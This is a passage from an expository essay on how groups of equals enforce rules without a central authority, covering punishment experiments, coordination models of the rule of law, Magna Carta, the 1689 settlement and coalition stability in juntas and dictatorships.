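Members can also pay into a fund for punishing defectors before they know whether they will need it, much as townspeople pay for a police force. Sigmund and colleagues call this pool punishment and compare it with peer punishment, in which individuals fine offenders themselves and bear the cost afterwards. Advance payments show who contributes to enforcement even if nobody breaks the rule.

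In their simulations, five players at a time can join a common project. Each contribution of 1 is tripled and split equally among the other four. If everyone contributes, each player earns 2, and if nobody does, each earns 0. A player can also sit out and earn 1. Members of the fund pay another 0.7 each round, so even when all five players are members, each earns only 1.3.

The simulated players copy whoever earns more. When nobody punishes players who don't pay for enforcement (second-order free riders), peer punishers prevail most of the time, but the free riders sometimes spread and cooperation breaks down until peer punishment can start again. When the fund fines these free riders as well as defectors, its members take over and cooperation becomes very stable, though they give up about a third of their income to achieve this.

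Zhang, Li and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, studied the same choice in the laboratory. According to IIASA, the Austrian institute that published the simulations, players increasingly chose the fund when they could punish non-payers. Otherwise, most stayed with peer punishment, and cooperation was less stable.

A fund does not suit every group. In the simulations, both kinds of punishment arise only if players can sit out the project. If they have to take part, they all end up free riding. Herders who have no other meadow may be unable to sit out. Sigmund and colleagues also leave open who would keep the fund's managers honest.

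In the simplest version of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, one member stops producing and becomes a specialist enforcer. If a producer shirks, the enforcer punishes him once and everyone goes back to cooperating. If the enforcer fails to punish, all the producers stop cooperating for good. The enforcer shares in the benefits of cooperation, so he has a reason to punish shirkers.

Suppose there are four producers and each one's cooperation is worth 2 a round to the enforcer. With a discount factor of 0.9, losing those 8 units in every later round would be equivalent to losing 72 today, so he would accept a loss of up to 72 to carry out a single punishment. If the producers also suspended cooperation with one another, the offender would lose more, but the enforcer would gain less by punishing and would put less effort into it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that the producers should leave the punishment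 entirely to him if each unit of his effort always takes at least one unit from the offender.

An enforcer is worth having if the group is large, its members are patient, or the enforcer is effective. In the model, this group of five is guaranteed to do better without an enforcer only if the enforcer's first unit of effort imposes a loss of less than about 0.02 units on an offender.

The weak point is the producers' threat to stop cooperating if the enforcer lets an offender go. Carrying it out would hurt all of them, so they may prefer to overlook his lapse, just as Farrell and Maskin's players may prefer to forgive a cheat. The enforcer might also use his power to rob the producers, though an enforcer strong enough to rob them all would hardly be their peer. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note this danger but do not model it separately.

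The enforcer's motive also depends on whom the rule protects. If the producers' restraint benefits only outsiders, the enforcer's gain of 2 units per producer falls to zero, and he would spend nothing on punishing. The indispensable punisher in Boyd et al.'s model would also lose his motive, since he takes part to preserve benefits that he shares. Outsiders could pay the peers to enforce the rule, but the peers would then be working for the outsiders.

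### What people do in the laboratory

In *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested whether people could protect a shared resource by talking, by fining one another, or by doing both. Ostrom describes the experiments in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2010). Eight participants divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource whose return depended on how much everyone put in. The group would have earned the most by putting a total of 36 tokens into the resource, but game theory predicted they would put in 64. When they could neither talk nor fine one another, they put in even more.

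When participants could pay to fine one another, they did so often. Their gross earnings rose, but the fines cost so much that net earnings fell substantially. A few participants seem to have fined others in revenge for being fined.

Talking worked much better. Participants who met face to face usually agreed on a strategy, and their joint earnings rose a great deal even though no one could enforce a promise. They saw only the total put into the resource, so when it was too high, they couldn't tell who was responsible and could only scold the whole group. Groups that talked and then chose to set up their own system of fines did best, earning 90% of the maximum after paying for the fines. Since these groups chose the system, they may have been more cooperative to begin with.

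Ostrom worked on a later experiment in which participants moved figures around a screen to harvest tokens from a simulated landscape. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports the same ranking, with communication above penalties. Ostrom also describes a forest-harvesting game played by Colombian villagers, in which those who could talk took less than those who faced an official limit with a one in sixteen chance of inspection.

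The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter set the pattern for many later experiments on peer punishment, including recent ones with AI agents as players. In their 2000 experiment, people played in groups of four for ten rounds and received 20 tokens each round. Each token given to a common project returned 0.4 tokens to every member, so the giver lost 0.6 while the group gained 0.6. *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004) recounts that when groups changed every round, players gave an average of 3.7 tokens without punishment and 11.5 with it. In the last round, the averages were 1.9 and about 12.

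In Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment, no two players met more than once, so a punisher could not gain from the target's better behaviour later. People still paid to punish. Fehr and Gächter called this altruistic punishment, and it suggested that human groups might have less trouble with second-order free riding than the theory implies.

Herrmann et al. (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, found that the effect of punishment on cooperation varies greatly between cities. They ran a similar game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, from Boston to Muscat. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds, and each token spent on punishment took three from the target. With punishment, students in Boston gave an average of 18 of their 20 tokens, while those in Athens gave 5.7. Without punishment, the city averages ranged only from 4.9 to 11.5.

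The cities differed mainly in whom students punished. In every city, students punished those who gave less than they did. In some, they also punished those who gave as much or more, sometimes just as harshly. Contributions were lower in cities with more of this antisocial punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.90. In five of the 16 cities, the chance to punish did not significantly change contributions.

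Revenge is a likely reason that players punished high contributors. Players who had just been punished were more likely to do so. They did not know who had punished them, but they could guess that it was somebody who had given more. Other players may have wanted to bring down people who made them look selfish.

Students punished cooperators more in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. Herrmann et al. conclude that informal punishment and good legal institutions support each other. If so, peer enforcement may work worst where no higher authority exists, which is where people most need peer enforcement. But the evidence is a correlation across 16 groups of students, and firms or governments might behave differently.

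### When the target hits back

In Fehr and Gächter's game, a punished player could not retaliate directly. Nikiforakis added a stage in which punished players could pay to punish their punishers. He ran three sessions of 12 students each, with groups that changed every round. The students also played the game without any punishment.

| Nikiforakis's sessions | Average gift without punishment | Average gift with punishment and retaliation |
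|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 3.97 | 6.80 |
| Session 2 | 3.55 | 2.47 |
| Session 3 | 3.24 | 5.83 |

Contributions rose in two sessions and fell in the third, but they declined over the rounds when all conditions with retaliation were pooled. By the last round, the average contribution was 3.08 tokens, compared with 9.25 in a separate session where players could punish but not retaliate. Players retaliated against about a quarter of the 136 punishments. More than half of these retaliations were as severe as the original punishment, and 13% were more severe.

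These samples are small, but *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) reached a similar conclusion. Cooperators became less willing to punish when free riders could retaliate. Cooperation then broke down, and groups earned less than those without punishment.

Retaliation matters most when the target is as strong as the punisher. Suppose a member loses 1 by punishing an offender and expects to gain 2 from the offender's better behaviour. If the offender can strike back and inflict a further loss of 3, punishing is worthwhile if he does so a quarter of the time (an expected total loss of 1.75) but not if he does so half the time (2.5). A weak offender who could inflict a further loss of only 0.5 would not deter the punisher even if he always struck back.

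Peers can threaten one another because each is powerful enough to hurt the other, but that same power makes the threats dangerous to carry out. *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2016) notes that players who pay to punish in two-player games often finish with less than those who don't. Some researchers have suggested that this is because the games unrealistically make all players equally powerful.

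Equality can also make it harder to decide who should act. In some versions of Diekmann and Przepiorka's theft game, punishing cost one victim less than it cost the other two. Groups mostly left the punishing to that victim, without discussing it. The table shows how often somebody punished a theft, and how often players stole in the second half of the experiment, when a punished thief also paid a penalty of 60.

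| Cost to each victim | Thefts punished | Chances to steal taken |
|---|---|---|
| 25 for all three | 73% | 39% |
| 25 for one, 35 for the others | 81% | 21% |
| 55 for all three | 44% | 63% |
| 55 for one, 65 for the others | 60% | 41% |

Punishing cost two of the three victims more in the unequal groups than in the equal ones, and cost the third the same. Yet the unequal groups punished more thefts and suffered fewer, because everyone could tell which victim was expected to punish. The thief could not retaliate in this game, so the advantage came from better coordination rather than from greater safety from retaliation.

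*Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace, 2010) found no such advantage in a game where some players could do more damage than others at the same cost to themselves. Unequal groups cooperated as much as equal groups with the same average punishing power, and were just as efficient. The stronger players punished more and earned more, but contributed about as much as the weaker ones. The two experiments may differ because one punisher is enough to undo a theft, whereas in a contribution game several players' punishments can add up, and it matters less who goes first. Neither experiment suggests that equality makes punishment easier.

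Andrighetto et al. used a game with retaliation in which players could recognise one another from round to round. Players contributed and earned more whenever they could communicate. The study did not find that retaliation lowered cooperation compared with earlier results from games without it. Peers who can talk may therefore avoid the breakdown in cooperation that Nikiforakis saw among strangers.

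### Punishment outside the laboratory

The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that researchers had read too much into these experiments. He accepted that people will pay to punish free riders in a laboratory, but found little evidence that they do so on their own initiative elsewhere. In field studies of small societies, people mostly gossip about offenders, mock them or avoid them, which takes little effort and carries little risk. When they use heavier punishments, they usually act together and with the community's approval.

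In *The punishment that sustains cooperation is often coordinated and costly*, Bowles, Boyd and colleagues replied that disciplining defectors is essential in small societies without formal institutions and often involves some loss for the punisher. They concede a good deal to Guala by calling punishment "often coordinated" in the title, since he too thought that real punishment was usually coordinated. The remaining dispute is mainly over how much punishers lose.

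Laboratory games predict some behaviour in the field. Ostrom cites an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt with Brazilian fishers. Those who gave more to a common project in the game also fished with larger-mesh nets, which let young fish escape. This shows that cooperative people cooperate in both settings, but not whether they also punish in both.

Ostrom's own field research fits Guala's description fairly well. Her team compared case studies of 44 groups of fishers and 47 irrigation systems. All the groups that had organised themselves monitored their members and punished rule-breakers locally. None used the endless punishment described in the simple folk theorem.

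Successful groups tended to use graduated sanctions, which start very low and become heavier if a member keeps breaking the rule. A small first fine puts little burden on the punisher, gives the offender little reason to retaliate, and does limited harm if the group has accused the wrong person. Suppose a herder gains 1 each season by overgrazing, and the group fines him 0.5 for the first offence and 3 for each later one. He comes out 0.5 ahead the first time but loses 2 each time after that. Graduated sanctions are weaker against someone who plans a single large defection, because he would face only the lowest fine.

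Graduated sanctions are one of the design principles that Ostrom drew from long-lasting institutions. Others include monitors who answer to the users, cheap ways to settle disputes and a say for users in making the rules. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed studies that had tested these principles. Ostrom reports that an early version of the review covered more than 100 studies, and that two-thirds of them confirmed that robust systems had most of the principles and failed ones did not. The version published in 2010 covered 91 studies and also found good support for the principles. These results support the principles as a set but can't show how much graduated sanctions contribute on their own.

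Ostrom and two colleagues studied 178 groups of forest users and found that forests were denser where users monitored more. This held after accounting for how organised the groups were, how much they depended on the forest and how much social capital they had. Denser forests may explain some of the monitoring, since people have more reason to guard a forest that still has trees.

Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld found in 2010 that some people do more of this work than others. They studied 49 groups of forest users in Ethiopia and used an experiment to identify conditional cooperators, people who contribute if others do. Groups with more conditional cooperators had forests in better condition, and patrolling was an important way these members held others to the rules. They patrolled in their own time, which is evidence against the view that nobody outside the laboratory makes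 a real sacrifice to enforce rules. But they also used the forests they patrolled, so they had a stake in protecting them.

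## Agreement on what counts as a violation

Members who are willing to punish a defector may still fail to do so if they disagree about whether he broke the rule. Suppose four herders must act together to shut a fifth out of the meadow, and their rule allows ten cattle each. The fifth brings ten cows and three calves. If only two of the four think calves count, he stays. He may stay even if all four think calves count, because a herder who isn't sure what the other three think won't want to confront him alone.

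### A ruler who pays one group to look away

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the protection of citizens' rights as a problem of agreeing on what counts as a violation. In its model, a ruler faces two groups of citizens and can overpower either one, but not both. A group loses something by resisting him even if resistance succeeds, and it succeeds only if both groups resist. The ruler can also share what he takes from one group with the other.

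In *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, Cason and Mui (2012) assign payoffs to the model. When the ruler robs a group, it loses 6 but he gains only 3, because half of what he takes is wasted. If he robs only one group, he gives 1 of his 3 to the other. A group loses 1 by resisting. The table compares each outcome with the ruler leaving both groups alone.

| Ruler's choice | Who resists | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
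|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robs both | nobody | +6 | −6 | −6 |
| Robs both | A and B | no gain | −1 | −1 |
| Robs A, pays B | nobody | +2 | −6 | +1 |
| Robs A, pays B | A alone | +2 | −7 | +1 |
| Robs A, pays B | A and B | no gain | −1 | −1 |

If the ruler and the two groups meet only once, the ruler always robs somebody. When he robs A and pays B, B does better by keeping the payment, whatever A does. A knows this and gives in. When he robs both, each group would resist if it expected the other to, but neither wants to resist alone and lose 7. The game has three equilibria: he robs both and they give in, he robs only A, or he robs only B.

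Repetition gives B a reason to help A. Weingast considers a strategy in which each group resists every robbery as long as the other always has. If either gives in, cooperation ends and the ruler robs both from then on. If B resists on A's behalf, it gives up its payment of 1 and spends another 1, but avoids losing 6 in every later round. This is worthwhile when 6d/(1 − d) is at least 2, that is, when d is at least 1/4. A ruler who expects both groups to resist leaves them alone.

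But the bad outcome remains possible. If the ruler robs A in every round regardless of what happened before, and A and B each expect the other to do nothing, neither resists, however patient they are. So the same citizens with the same interests may live under a restrained ruler or a predatory one, depending on what each group expects of the other.

A clear public rule can settle those expectations. Game theorists call such a rule focal, meaning that people converge on it because each expects the others to. To see why clarity matters, suppose that the ruler has robbed both groups and that each group would lose 4 rather than 1 by resisting, because rebellion is dangerous. Each will now resist only if it sees at least a two in three chance that the other will. If the seizure is open to argument, and each group independently has a 60% chance of regarding it as a breach, neither resists, even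 in the 36% of cases where both think the ruler broke the rule. If each would recognise the breach 95% of the time, both can resist with some confidence.

The rule also has to be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. If each group learned the rule from a private letter, the first might wonder whether the second had received its letter, or whether the second had the same doubt about the first. Reading the rule aloud to both groups together removes these doubts.

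### When everyone can see the breach

Cason and Mui point out that repeated interaction can also help the ruler. If B resists on A's behalf, the ruler can make B his next victim, and fear of this may stop B from resisting.

In the main experiment, 378 participants played the game repeatedly in groups of three. After every round, all three players saw one another's choices and earnings, so nobody could doubt what the leader had done. Yet when the other two players could not communicate, leaders still robbed one of them and paid the other at least half the time. In the eight-round games where exploitation persisted, nine leaders met resistance in the first round only from the player they had favoured, and eight of them took revenge by targeting that player next.

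Favoured players resisted more when the experimenters reshuffled the labels each round so that the leader couldn't tell who had resisted before. Letting the two players privately send nonbinding signals about whether they intended to resist reduced exploitation substantially, and coordinated the players better than the record of past resistance did. The favoured player's signal mattered most, because that player's help was in doubt. Cason and Mui (2015), in *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, found the same rates of exploitation and resistance when teams rather than individuals made the decisions.

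Punishers may therefore need more than an obvious breach. They also do better if they can tell one another that they will act and can keep the offender from learning which of them started the punishment.

### What a rule needs before peers can punish by it

Experimenters can define a breach exactly, but traders and citizens have to apply their rules to cases that nobody foresaw. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) ask how people could do this without a central enforcer. They drop the assumption, made in the model of medieval fairs, that everyone agrees on what cheating is. That agreement let the fairs' private judges simply record who had cheated.

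One model has two buyers and a seller who sometimes gets a chance to cut corners. A boycott by one buyer is too weak to deter him, but a joint boycott lasting one round is enough. Each buyer has their own view of what counts as cheating, which neither the seller nor the other buyer can work out. The buyers therefore rely on an institution, such as a court or a council of elders, that publicly declares whether a delivery was wrongful but cannot punish anyone.

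A buyer joins a boycott over the other buyer's loss because staying out would suggest that she no longer thinks the institution's verdicts are worth supporting. If she stayed out, the other buyer and the seller would expect no more joint boycotts, and the seller could cheat both buyers.

Her willingness to boycott depends on how often the institution agrees with her. Suppose she pays 6 for a delivery worth 10, and that without any deterrent one delivery in twenty would be worthless. Buying is then worth 3.5 a round to her on average, which she gives up when she boycotts. Deterring every bad delivery would save her 0.5 a round, or 4.5 over all later rounds with a discount factor of 0.9. She will boycott only if the institution condemns at least 78% of the deliveries that she would condemn herself. If there is also a one in five chance that the other buyer won't join and the boycott will achieve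 nothing, that figure rises to 97%. If the chance is one in four, she won't boycott even if the institution always agrees with her.

Several features that lawyers associate with the rule of law help keep both buyers participating. The buyers must be able to predict the verdict in a new case, so the institution needs general principles that don't keep changing. One body must have final authority, or the buyers will cite different authorities. Its verdicts must not depend on who is judging, which rules out letting one buyer decide by her private standard. The process must also be open, so that a buyer with unusual needs can argue that the rule should cover them.

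The rule only has to serve the people whose help the group needs to enforce it. If two members of an elite can deter the seller on their own, they may settle on a rule against cheating aristocrats that doesn't protect peasants.

### The twenty-five barons

In 1215 a group of English barons drew up a procedure for punishing their king. King John had taxed them heavily to pay for wars in France that he lost. They rebelled, seized London and forced him to accept the charter now known as Magna Carta. Under clause 61, the barons would choose 25 among themselves to enforce it. If the king or his officials broke the charter, four of the 25 would ask him to put things right. If he failed to do so within 40 days, the 25 could seize his castles, lands and possessions until he did, though they could not harm him, the queen or their children. Anyone who wished could swear an oath to help the 25.

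The clause specified who would punish violations, set a deadline, and let a majority of the 25 decide when they disagreed. Even so, the two sides were at war again within about three months.

*An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* (Leeson and Suarez 2016) applies Weingast's approach to this failure. It attributes the failure to the charter's vague terms rather than to a lack of willing punishers, since the barons had just shown that they could rebel together. The charter required the king to abolish "evil customs" in the royal forests without saying which customs were evil, and to return property that he had taken "unjustly", with the 25 deciding disputes. Some barons took advantage of this. In their commentary on the charter, the historians of the Magna Carta Project describe how William de Mowbray, one of the 25, claimed York Castle by citing an inquest that had almost certainly never taken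 place.

In Weingast's model, deterrence fails when the punishers cannot coordinate. The rebel barons may have agreed among themselves on what counted as a violation, but they disagreed with the king. That can ruin deterrence just as thoroughly, because a king who expects the committee to condemn him whatever he does gains nothing by complying.

Magna Carta also failed for reasons other than vagueness. John had agreed to it because the barons held London, and clause 61 left him so little authority that he preferred to risk another war. Pope Innocent III annulled the charter because the barons had forced John to accept it. Most people knew little of what it said because copies reached only a handful of communities.

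John died in 1216, leaving a nine-year-old heir, Henry III. Henry's guardians reissued the charter without clause 61 or the clauses on unjust seizures. In 1217 a separate charter set out the forest law in detail, and the government ordered the texts to be read aloud in full county courts. Henry confirmed the charter in 1225, when he needed the barons to pay for an army. Leeson and Suarez think these versions lasted because they were clearer and benefited both sides. That is plausible, but John's death also removed the king the barons distrusted most, so it is hard to tell how much the new wording contributed. Some of Henry's barons still went to war against him in the 1260s.

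### The settlement of 1689

Weingast applies his model to a later English conflict. Charles II weakened one party in Parliament, the Whigs, with the support of the other, the Tories. His brother and successor, James II, then turned on the Tories as well. Neither party now benefited from supporting the king, so they joined forces and replaced James in 1688 with William of Orange and his wife, Mary. The Bill of Rights of 1689 barred the monarch from levying taxes, suspending laws or keeping an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Whigs and Tories could both recognise a breach of these rules, even if they disagreed about a great deal else.

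North and Weingast argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that the new institutions let the government credibly promise to respect property. Their main evidence is that people became far more willing to lend to it. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and interest rates fell from 14% in the early 1690s to about 3% in the 1730s.

The main criticism is that 1689 changed much less than this suggests. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (Cox, 2012) summarises the critics' case that the most important reforms came gradually before the revolution, and that neither interest rates on government debt nor the protection of property improved sharply after it. Interest rates did take decades to fall. Cox defends a version of the original argument but bases it on different reforms. *Design and Evolution in Institutional Development*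 (Murrell, 2009) calls the Bill of Rights insignificant in its subtitle. It contrasts North and Weingast's view that the changes were deliberately designed with the economist Friedrich Hayek's view that they mostly summarised existing arrangements.

Narizny (2019), in *The Political-Economic Foundations of Representative Government*, argues that the settlement was neither innovative nor a compromise. He attributes it to the rise of commercial farming, which created a class of landowners whose income did not depend on royal favour. In Weingast's model, these landowners would be harder to buy off.

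If Murrell or Narizny is right, the Bill of Rights mostly recorded an agreement that the punishers had already reached. The coordination model could still explain how they held later monarchs to it. But better drafting is unlikely to help a group much if its members don't already want to restrain the same conduct.

### Conduct just short of the line

When a rule is clear, people know exactly how much they can do without breaking it. A herder with a limit of ten cattle will bring ten, and a king who needs consent to raise taxes may sell monopolies or demand loans instead.

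The herders can allow for this by setting the limit below the point where harm begins. If the meadow can feed eleven animals per herder, a limit of ten means each herder gives up one animal, and nobody needs to worry when the others graze the full ten. They could instead adopt a vague rule, such as a duty to graze "reasonably". Suppose someone brings thirteen animals, and each of four neighbours independently has a 70% chance of thinking this unreasonable. All four will agree that it is unreasonable only about 24% of the time. With a numerical limit that each neighbour applies correctly 98% of the time, all four will recognise the violation about 92% of the time. A court can work with vague standards because one judge's opinion settles the case, but peers often need several people to agree.

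The king is a harder case because he evades the rule by doing something it doesn't mention, and a wider margin won't stop him. The group needs a way to extend the rule to the new conduct, which is one reason to have an institution like Hadfield and Weingast's. He might also break the rule so slightly that nobody thinks it worth a war. Graduated sanctions would give the group a milder response.

### Rules that peers can and cannot police

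Peers find it much easier to police rules about acts they can see or count than rules about good faith, effort or intent.

| Rules that peers can police | Rules that leave room for argument |
|---|---|
| Move one fishing site east each day | Fish considerately |
| Deploy no more than 1,550 warheads | Do not seek a military advantage |
| Sell no more than your quota | Do your best to keep prices up |
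| Levy no tax without Parliament's consent | Return property that you took unjustly |

Effort is hard to police because poor results may be due to bad luck, just as low prices in Green and Porter's cartel may be due to weak demand instead of cheating. Intent is even harder to police, since two people can do the same thing for different reasons. A power that moves troops to its border may be preparing to attack or to defend itself, and its rivals can count the soldiers without learning which. Understandings between great powers, such as the rules of the Concert of Europe after 1815, are easier to enforce when they cover troop movements instead of motives.

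A group can sometimes replace a vague duty with one that can be counted. Forest users who want members to guard the trees can require each of them to patrol twice a month and sign a log. They can then agree on who missed a patrol, but a member who signs the log and then sleeps still counts as having complied. The group can instead let a trusted arbiter judge effort or intent. Everyone can act on the arbiter's verdict because it is public, but this works only if members accept verdicts that go against them. Under Magna Carta, King John had little reason to accept the verdicts of the 25 barons, who had claims against him.

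Even a clear rule does little for people its enforcers have no interest in protecting. Leeson and Suarez describe a charter that John confirmed in 1201, which gave England's Jews the right to live and move freely in the country and to own property. In 1290 Edward I expelled them all. The breach was unmistakable, but the barons did not resist, since they had asked for the expulsion in return for agreeing to a new tax.

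## Equal power, shifting power and coalitions

Members may agree that one of them has broken the rule and still be too weak to act. Comparable power removes that difficulty, but an equal can retaliate, as players did in Nikiforakis's experiments. Members strong enough to punish a cheat can also rob someone who has done nothing wrong.

Suppose five equally strong herders share a meadow worth 50 units a year, or 10 each. If four drive out the fifth, each of the four gets 12.5. If three drive out the other two, each gets almost 17. The majority gains even if the herders it expels never overgrazed. A rule against expelling honest herders wouldn't protect them, because only the herders who broke it would be left to enforce it.

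### Which coalitions are safe to join

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, study when the fear of being purged later is enough to stop members of a group from purging others now. In their model, which they published in revised form in 2008, each member has a fixed amount of power, and any members who together hold more than half of the group's power can eliminate the rest for good. The survivors divide the spoils in proportion to their power, so each wants the other survivors to hold as little power as possible. But the survivors can then purge one another by the same rule, and nobody can make a binding promise not to. A coalition is self-enforcing only if no part of it could eliminate the rest and then stay together itself. Weaker members who join a coalition that is not self-enforcing help bring about their own elimination.

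Suppose three members, called Three, Four and Five, have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them hold a majority of the 12 units and could oust the third. But if Four and Five ousted Three, Five would hold five-ninths of the remaining power and could then oust Four, so Four refuses to join Five. Three refuses to join either of the others for the same reason. No pair forms, and every member survives even though none of them trusts the others.

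Now add Ten, a member with a power of 10. A majority now requires more than 11 units.

| Coalition | Power, out of 22 | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Ten and one other | 13 to 15 | Ten eliminates the partner |
| Ten and two others | 17 to 19 | Ten eliminates both partners |
| Three, Four and Five | 12 | Nobody can safely eliminate anyone |

Three, Four and Five therefore remove Ten, who has broken no rule. He is still a peer in the sense used here, since he cannot defeat the other three together. He would be safer with less power. If he could permanently cut his power to 4.5, Three and Four would rather share with him than with Five, and the three of them would remove Five instead. A weak newcomer can also endanger a strong member. If someone with a power of 2 had joined instead of Ten, the newcomer, Three and Four would have held 9 of the 14 units of power and could have removed Five.

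When members are nearly equal in power, the same reasoning gives stable groups of 3, 7 or 15. A pair breaks up because one partner is always slightly stronger. Three members stay together because purging one would leave a pair, which would then break up. In a group of four or five, three members have a majority and can safely eliminate the rest, so the five herders would end up as three. The same happens in a group of six, because some three members will have slightly more than half the power. Seven is stable because three members are too few to win, and a faction of four, five or six would then shrink to three. In a group of 8 to 14, some seven members can always eliminate the rest, so the next stable size is 15. If members were exactly equal, the stable sizes would be 2, 4 or 8, since half is not a majority, but even the smallest difference in strength makes those sizes unstable.

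Members' fear of being eliminated next protects a rule-breaker as well as the innocent. If Five breaks a rule, Three and Four have enough power to expel him, but Three knows that she would be next. A threat to expel anyone from a group of three is therefore hard to believe. Similarly, if a group of seven nearly equal members expels a cheat, three of the remaining six can then eliminate the others. A fine is a more credible punishment in such groups because it leaves them intact. A group of four nearly equal members can expel one and become a stable group of three, but nothing ensures that the member expelled will be the cheat.

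Making expulsion harder doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a coalition needs more than two-thirds of the power to eliminate the rest. Four and Five hold 9 of the original 12 units, which is enough to oust Three. Once she is gone, Five has only five-ninths of the power and can't oust Four. The higher threshold therefore makes it safe for Four to join Five in ousting Three.

In the model the prize is fixed, so every removal leaves more for the survivors. This isn't true of traders who profit from dealing with one another. If each member of a group of five earns 3 from trading with each of the others, each makes 12, and expelling one would cut everyone else's income to 9. Members seem to have more to fear from one another when they are dividing land, offices or spoils than when they are trading.

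### Buying off an attacker

States have sometimes survived among stronger neighbours by giving something up. Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (1989) allow for this in *System stability and the balance of power*, and conclude that two kinds of stability are possible. They call a system stable when no state faces a possible loss of sovereignty. Resource stability is stricter, and requires that the distribution of wealth and power change only because some economies do better than others.

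In their theory, states want resources, and resources also determine who wins a war. Suppose three states, Three, Four and Five, are named for the units of resources they hold, and Four and Five threaten to divide Three between them. Three can hand one unit to Five, who then holds exactly half of the total of 12. Four will not help Five gain any more, because Five could then conquer everybody. Five has no reason to fight a war in which only Four gains. Three has lost a third of its resources but keeps its independence.

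A state has this protection only if some coalition needs it in order to win. If three states each have a power of 5 and a fourth has a power of 1, any two of the large states can defeat the third without help, so none of them has a reason to save the small one.

Niou and Ordeshook (1990) show in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* that a balance of power can secure every state's sovereignty without outside enforcement of agreements. They claim only that this result holds in at least one abstract world, like a physicist's frictionless plane.

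The two theories differ mainly in what a threatened member can offer. A state can cede a province or pay tribute, but a minister can't easily hand a third of his followers to a rival, who may find it safer to kill him. Acemoglu and colleagues' model therefore seems to fit politics within a ruling group better, while Niou and colleagues' theory suits states that can trade territory.

### The First Triumvirate

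Acemoglu and colleagues infer from the instability of pairs that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones. The best-known Roman example began around 60 BC, when Pompey, Crassus and Caesar agreed to support one another's ambitions. Pompey had the loyalty of his former soldiers, Crassus had a fortune, and Caesar soon had an army in Gaul. Crassus, whom the poet Lucan later compared to an isthmus keeping two seas apart, died fighting the Parthians in 53 BC. Caesar led his army into Italy in January 49 BC, and Pompey was dead by the end of 48 BC.

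This fits the theory, but other things had changed besides Crassus's death. Caesar's daughter Julia, who was married to Pompey, had died the year before. Caesar had conquered Gaul and gained a large veteran army, and the senators who feared him were courting Pompey. Caesar and Pompey also went more than three years without fighting after Crassus died, whereas in the model they would have fought at once.

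In later work, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin quote a different prediction by the economist Gordon Tullock. He expected a junta to shrink to one man as it excluded members whose plots had failed or as one member's plot succeeded. Rome's Second Triumvirate roughly followed this pattern. Octavian pushed out Lepidus, its weakest member, in 36 BC and defeated Mark Antony five years later.

The model holds everyone's power fixed, so Tullock may be right in the long run even if a group of three is stable at first. Three and Four can restrain Five only until his power exceeds their combined 7, after which he no longer needs either of them.

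### Allies who can still rebel

Dictators often begin as the leader of a group whose members could replace them. In *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes*, Svolik (2009) studies how such a leader uses his position to gain power at his allies' expense, and how they try to deter him by threatening a coup. He distinguishes contested dictatorships, where that threat is still credible, from established ones, where the leader has become too strong for it to deter him. In a 2012 book, Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and found that insiders had overthrown about two-thirds of them.

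A hypothetical example shows why the allies have to act early. Suppose their share of power is worth 10 to them and a coup has a 70% chance of success. A coup would leave them with their full share if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, so its expected value is 7. They have no reason to rebel while the leader keeps his side of the bargain, but if he cuts their share to 6, a coup becomes worthwhile. If they find out only after he has put his own men in charge of the palace guard, and the chance of success has fallen to 55%, the expected value of a coup is 5.5, which is less than the 6 they still have, so they submit.

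A patient leader can do even better by moving in small steps. Suppose each step takes 1 from the allies and lowers the chance of a successful coup by 5 percentage points. After the first step, the allies keep 9 if they submit and expect 6.5 if they rebel, so they submit. They submit again after the second, when the figures are 8 and 6. By the time they are indifferent, he has taken 6 of their original 10. They would rebel at the first step if they knew they would end up with 4, but he can claim at each step that it will be the last.

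The allies therefore need to see what the leader is doing while they can still stop him. Carles Boix and Svolik argued in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (2013) that ruling parties, legislatures and advisory councils can help them do this. A leader who has to meet regularly with his allies and share information finds it harder to cheat them secretly. The allies are also less likely to rebel over a misunderstanding, much as cartels with better information need fewer price wars. But these bodies work only while the allies could still remove him.

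The Soviet leadership had a Central Committee under both Stalin and Nikita Khrushchev, but Stalin's colleagues lost the power to use it against him. According to a speech Khrushchev gave in 1956, Stalin's police arrested and shot 98 of the 139 members and candidate members that the 1934 party congress had elected. In October 1964, Khrushchev's colleagues called him back from holiday and removed him, and the Committee approved.

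Giving allies more power is risky because an ally strong enough to defend his share may be strong enough to overthrow the ruler. Paine, who also models power-sharing in dictatorships, calls this a "threat-enhancing effect." Sharing power therefore does not clearly solve the problem of making promises credible, and rulers may prefer weak allies. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, explain in a similar way why dictators restrict the media and give loyalists jobs that require competence, even when this makes their officials less efficient.

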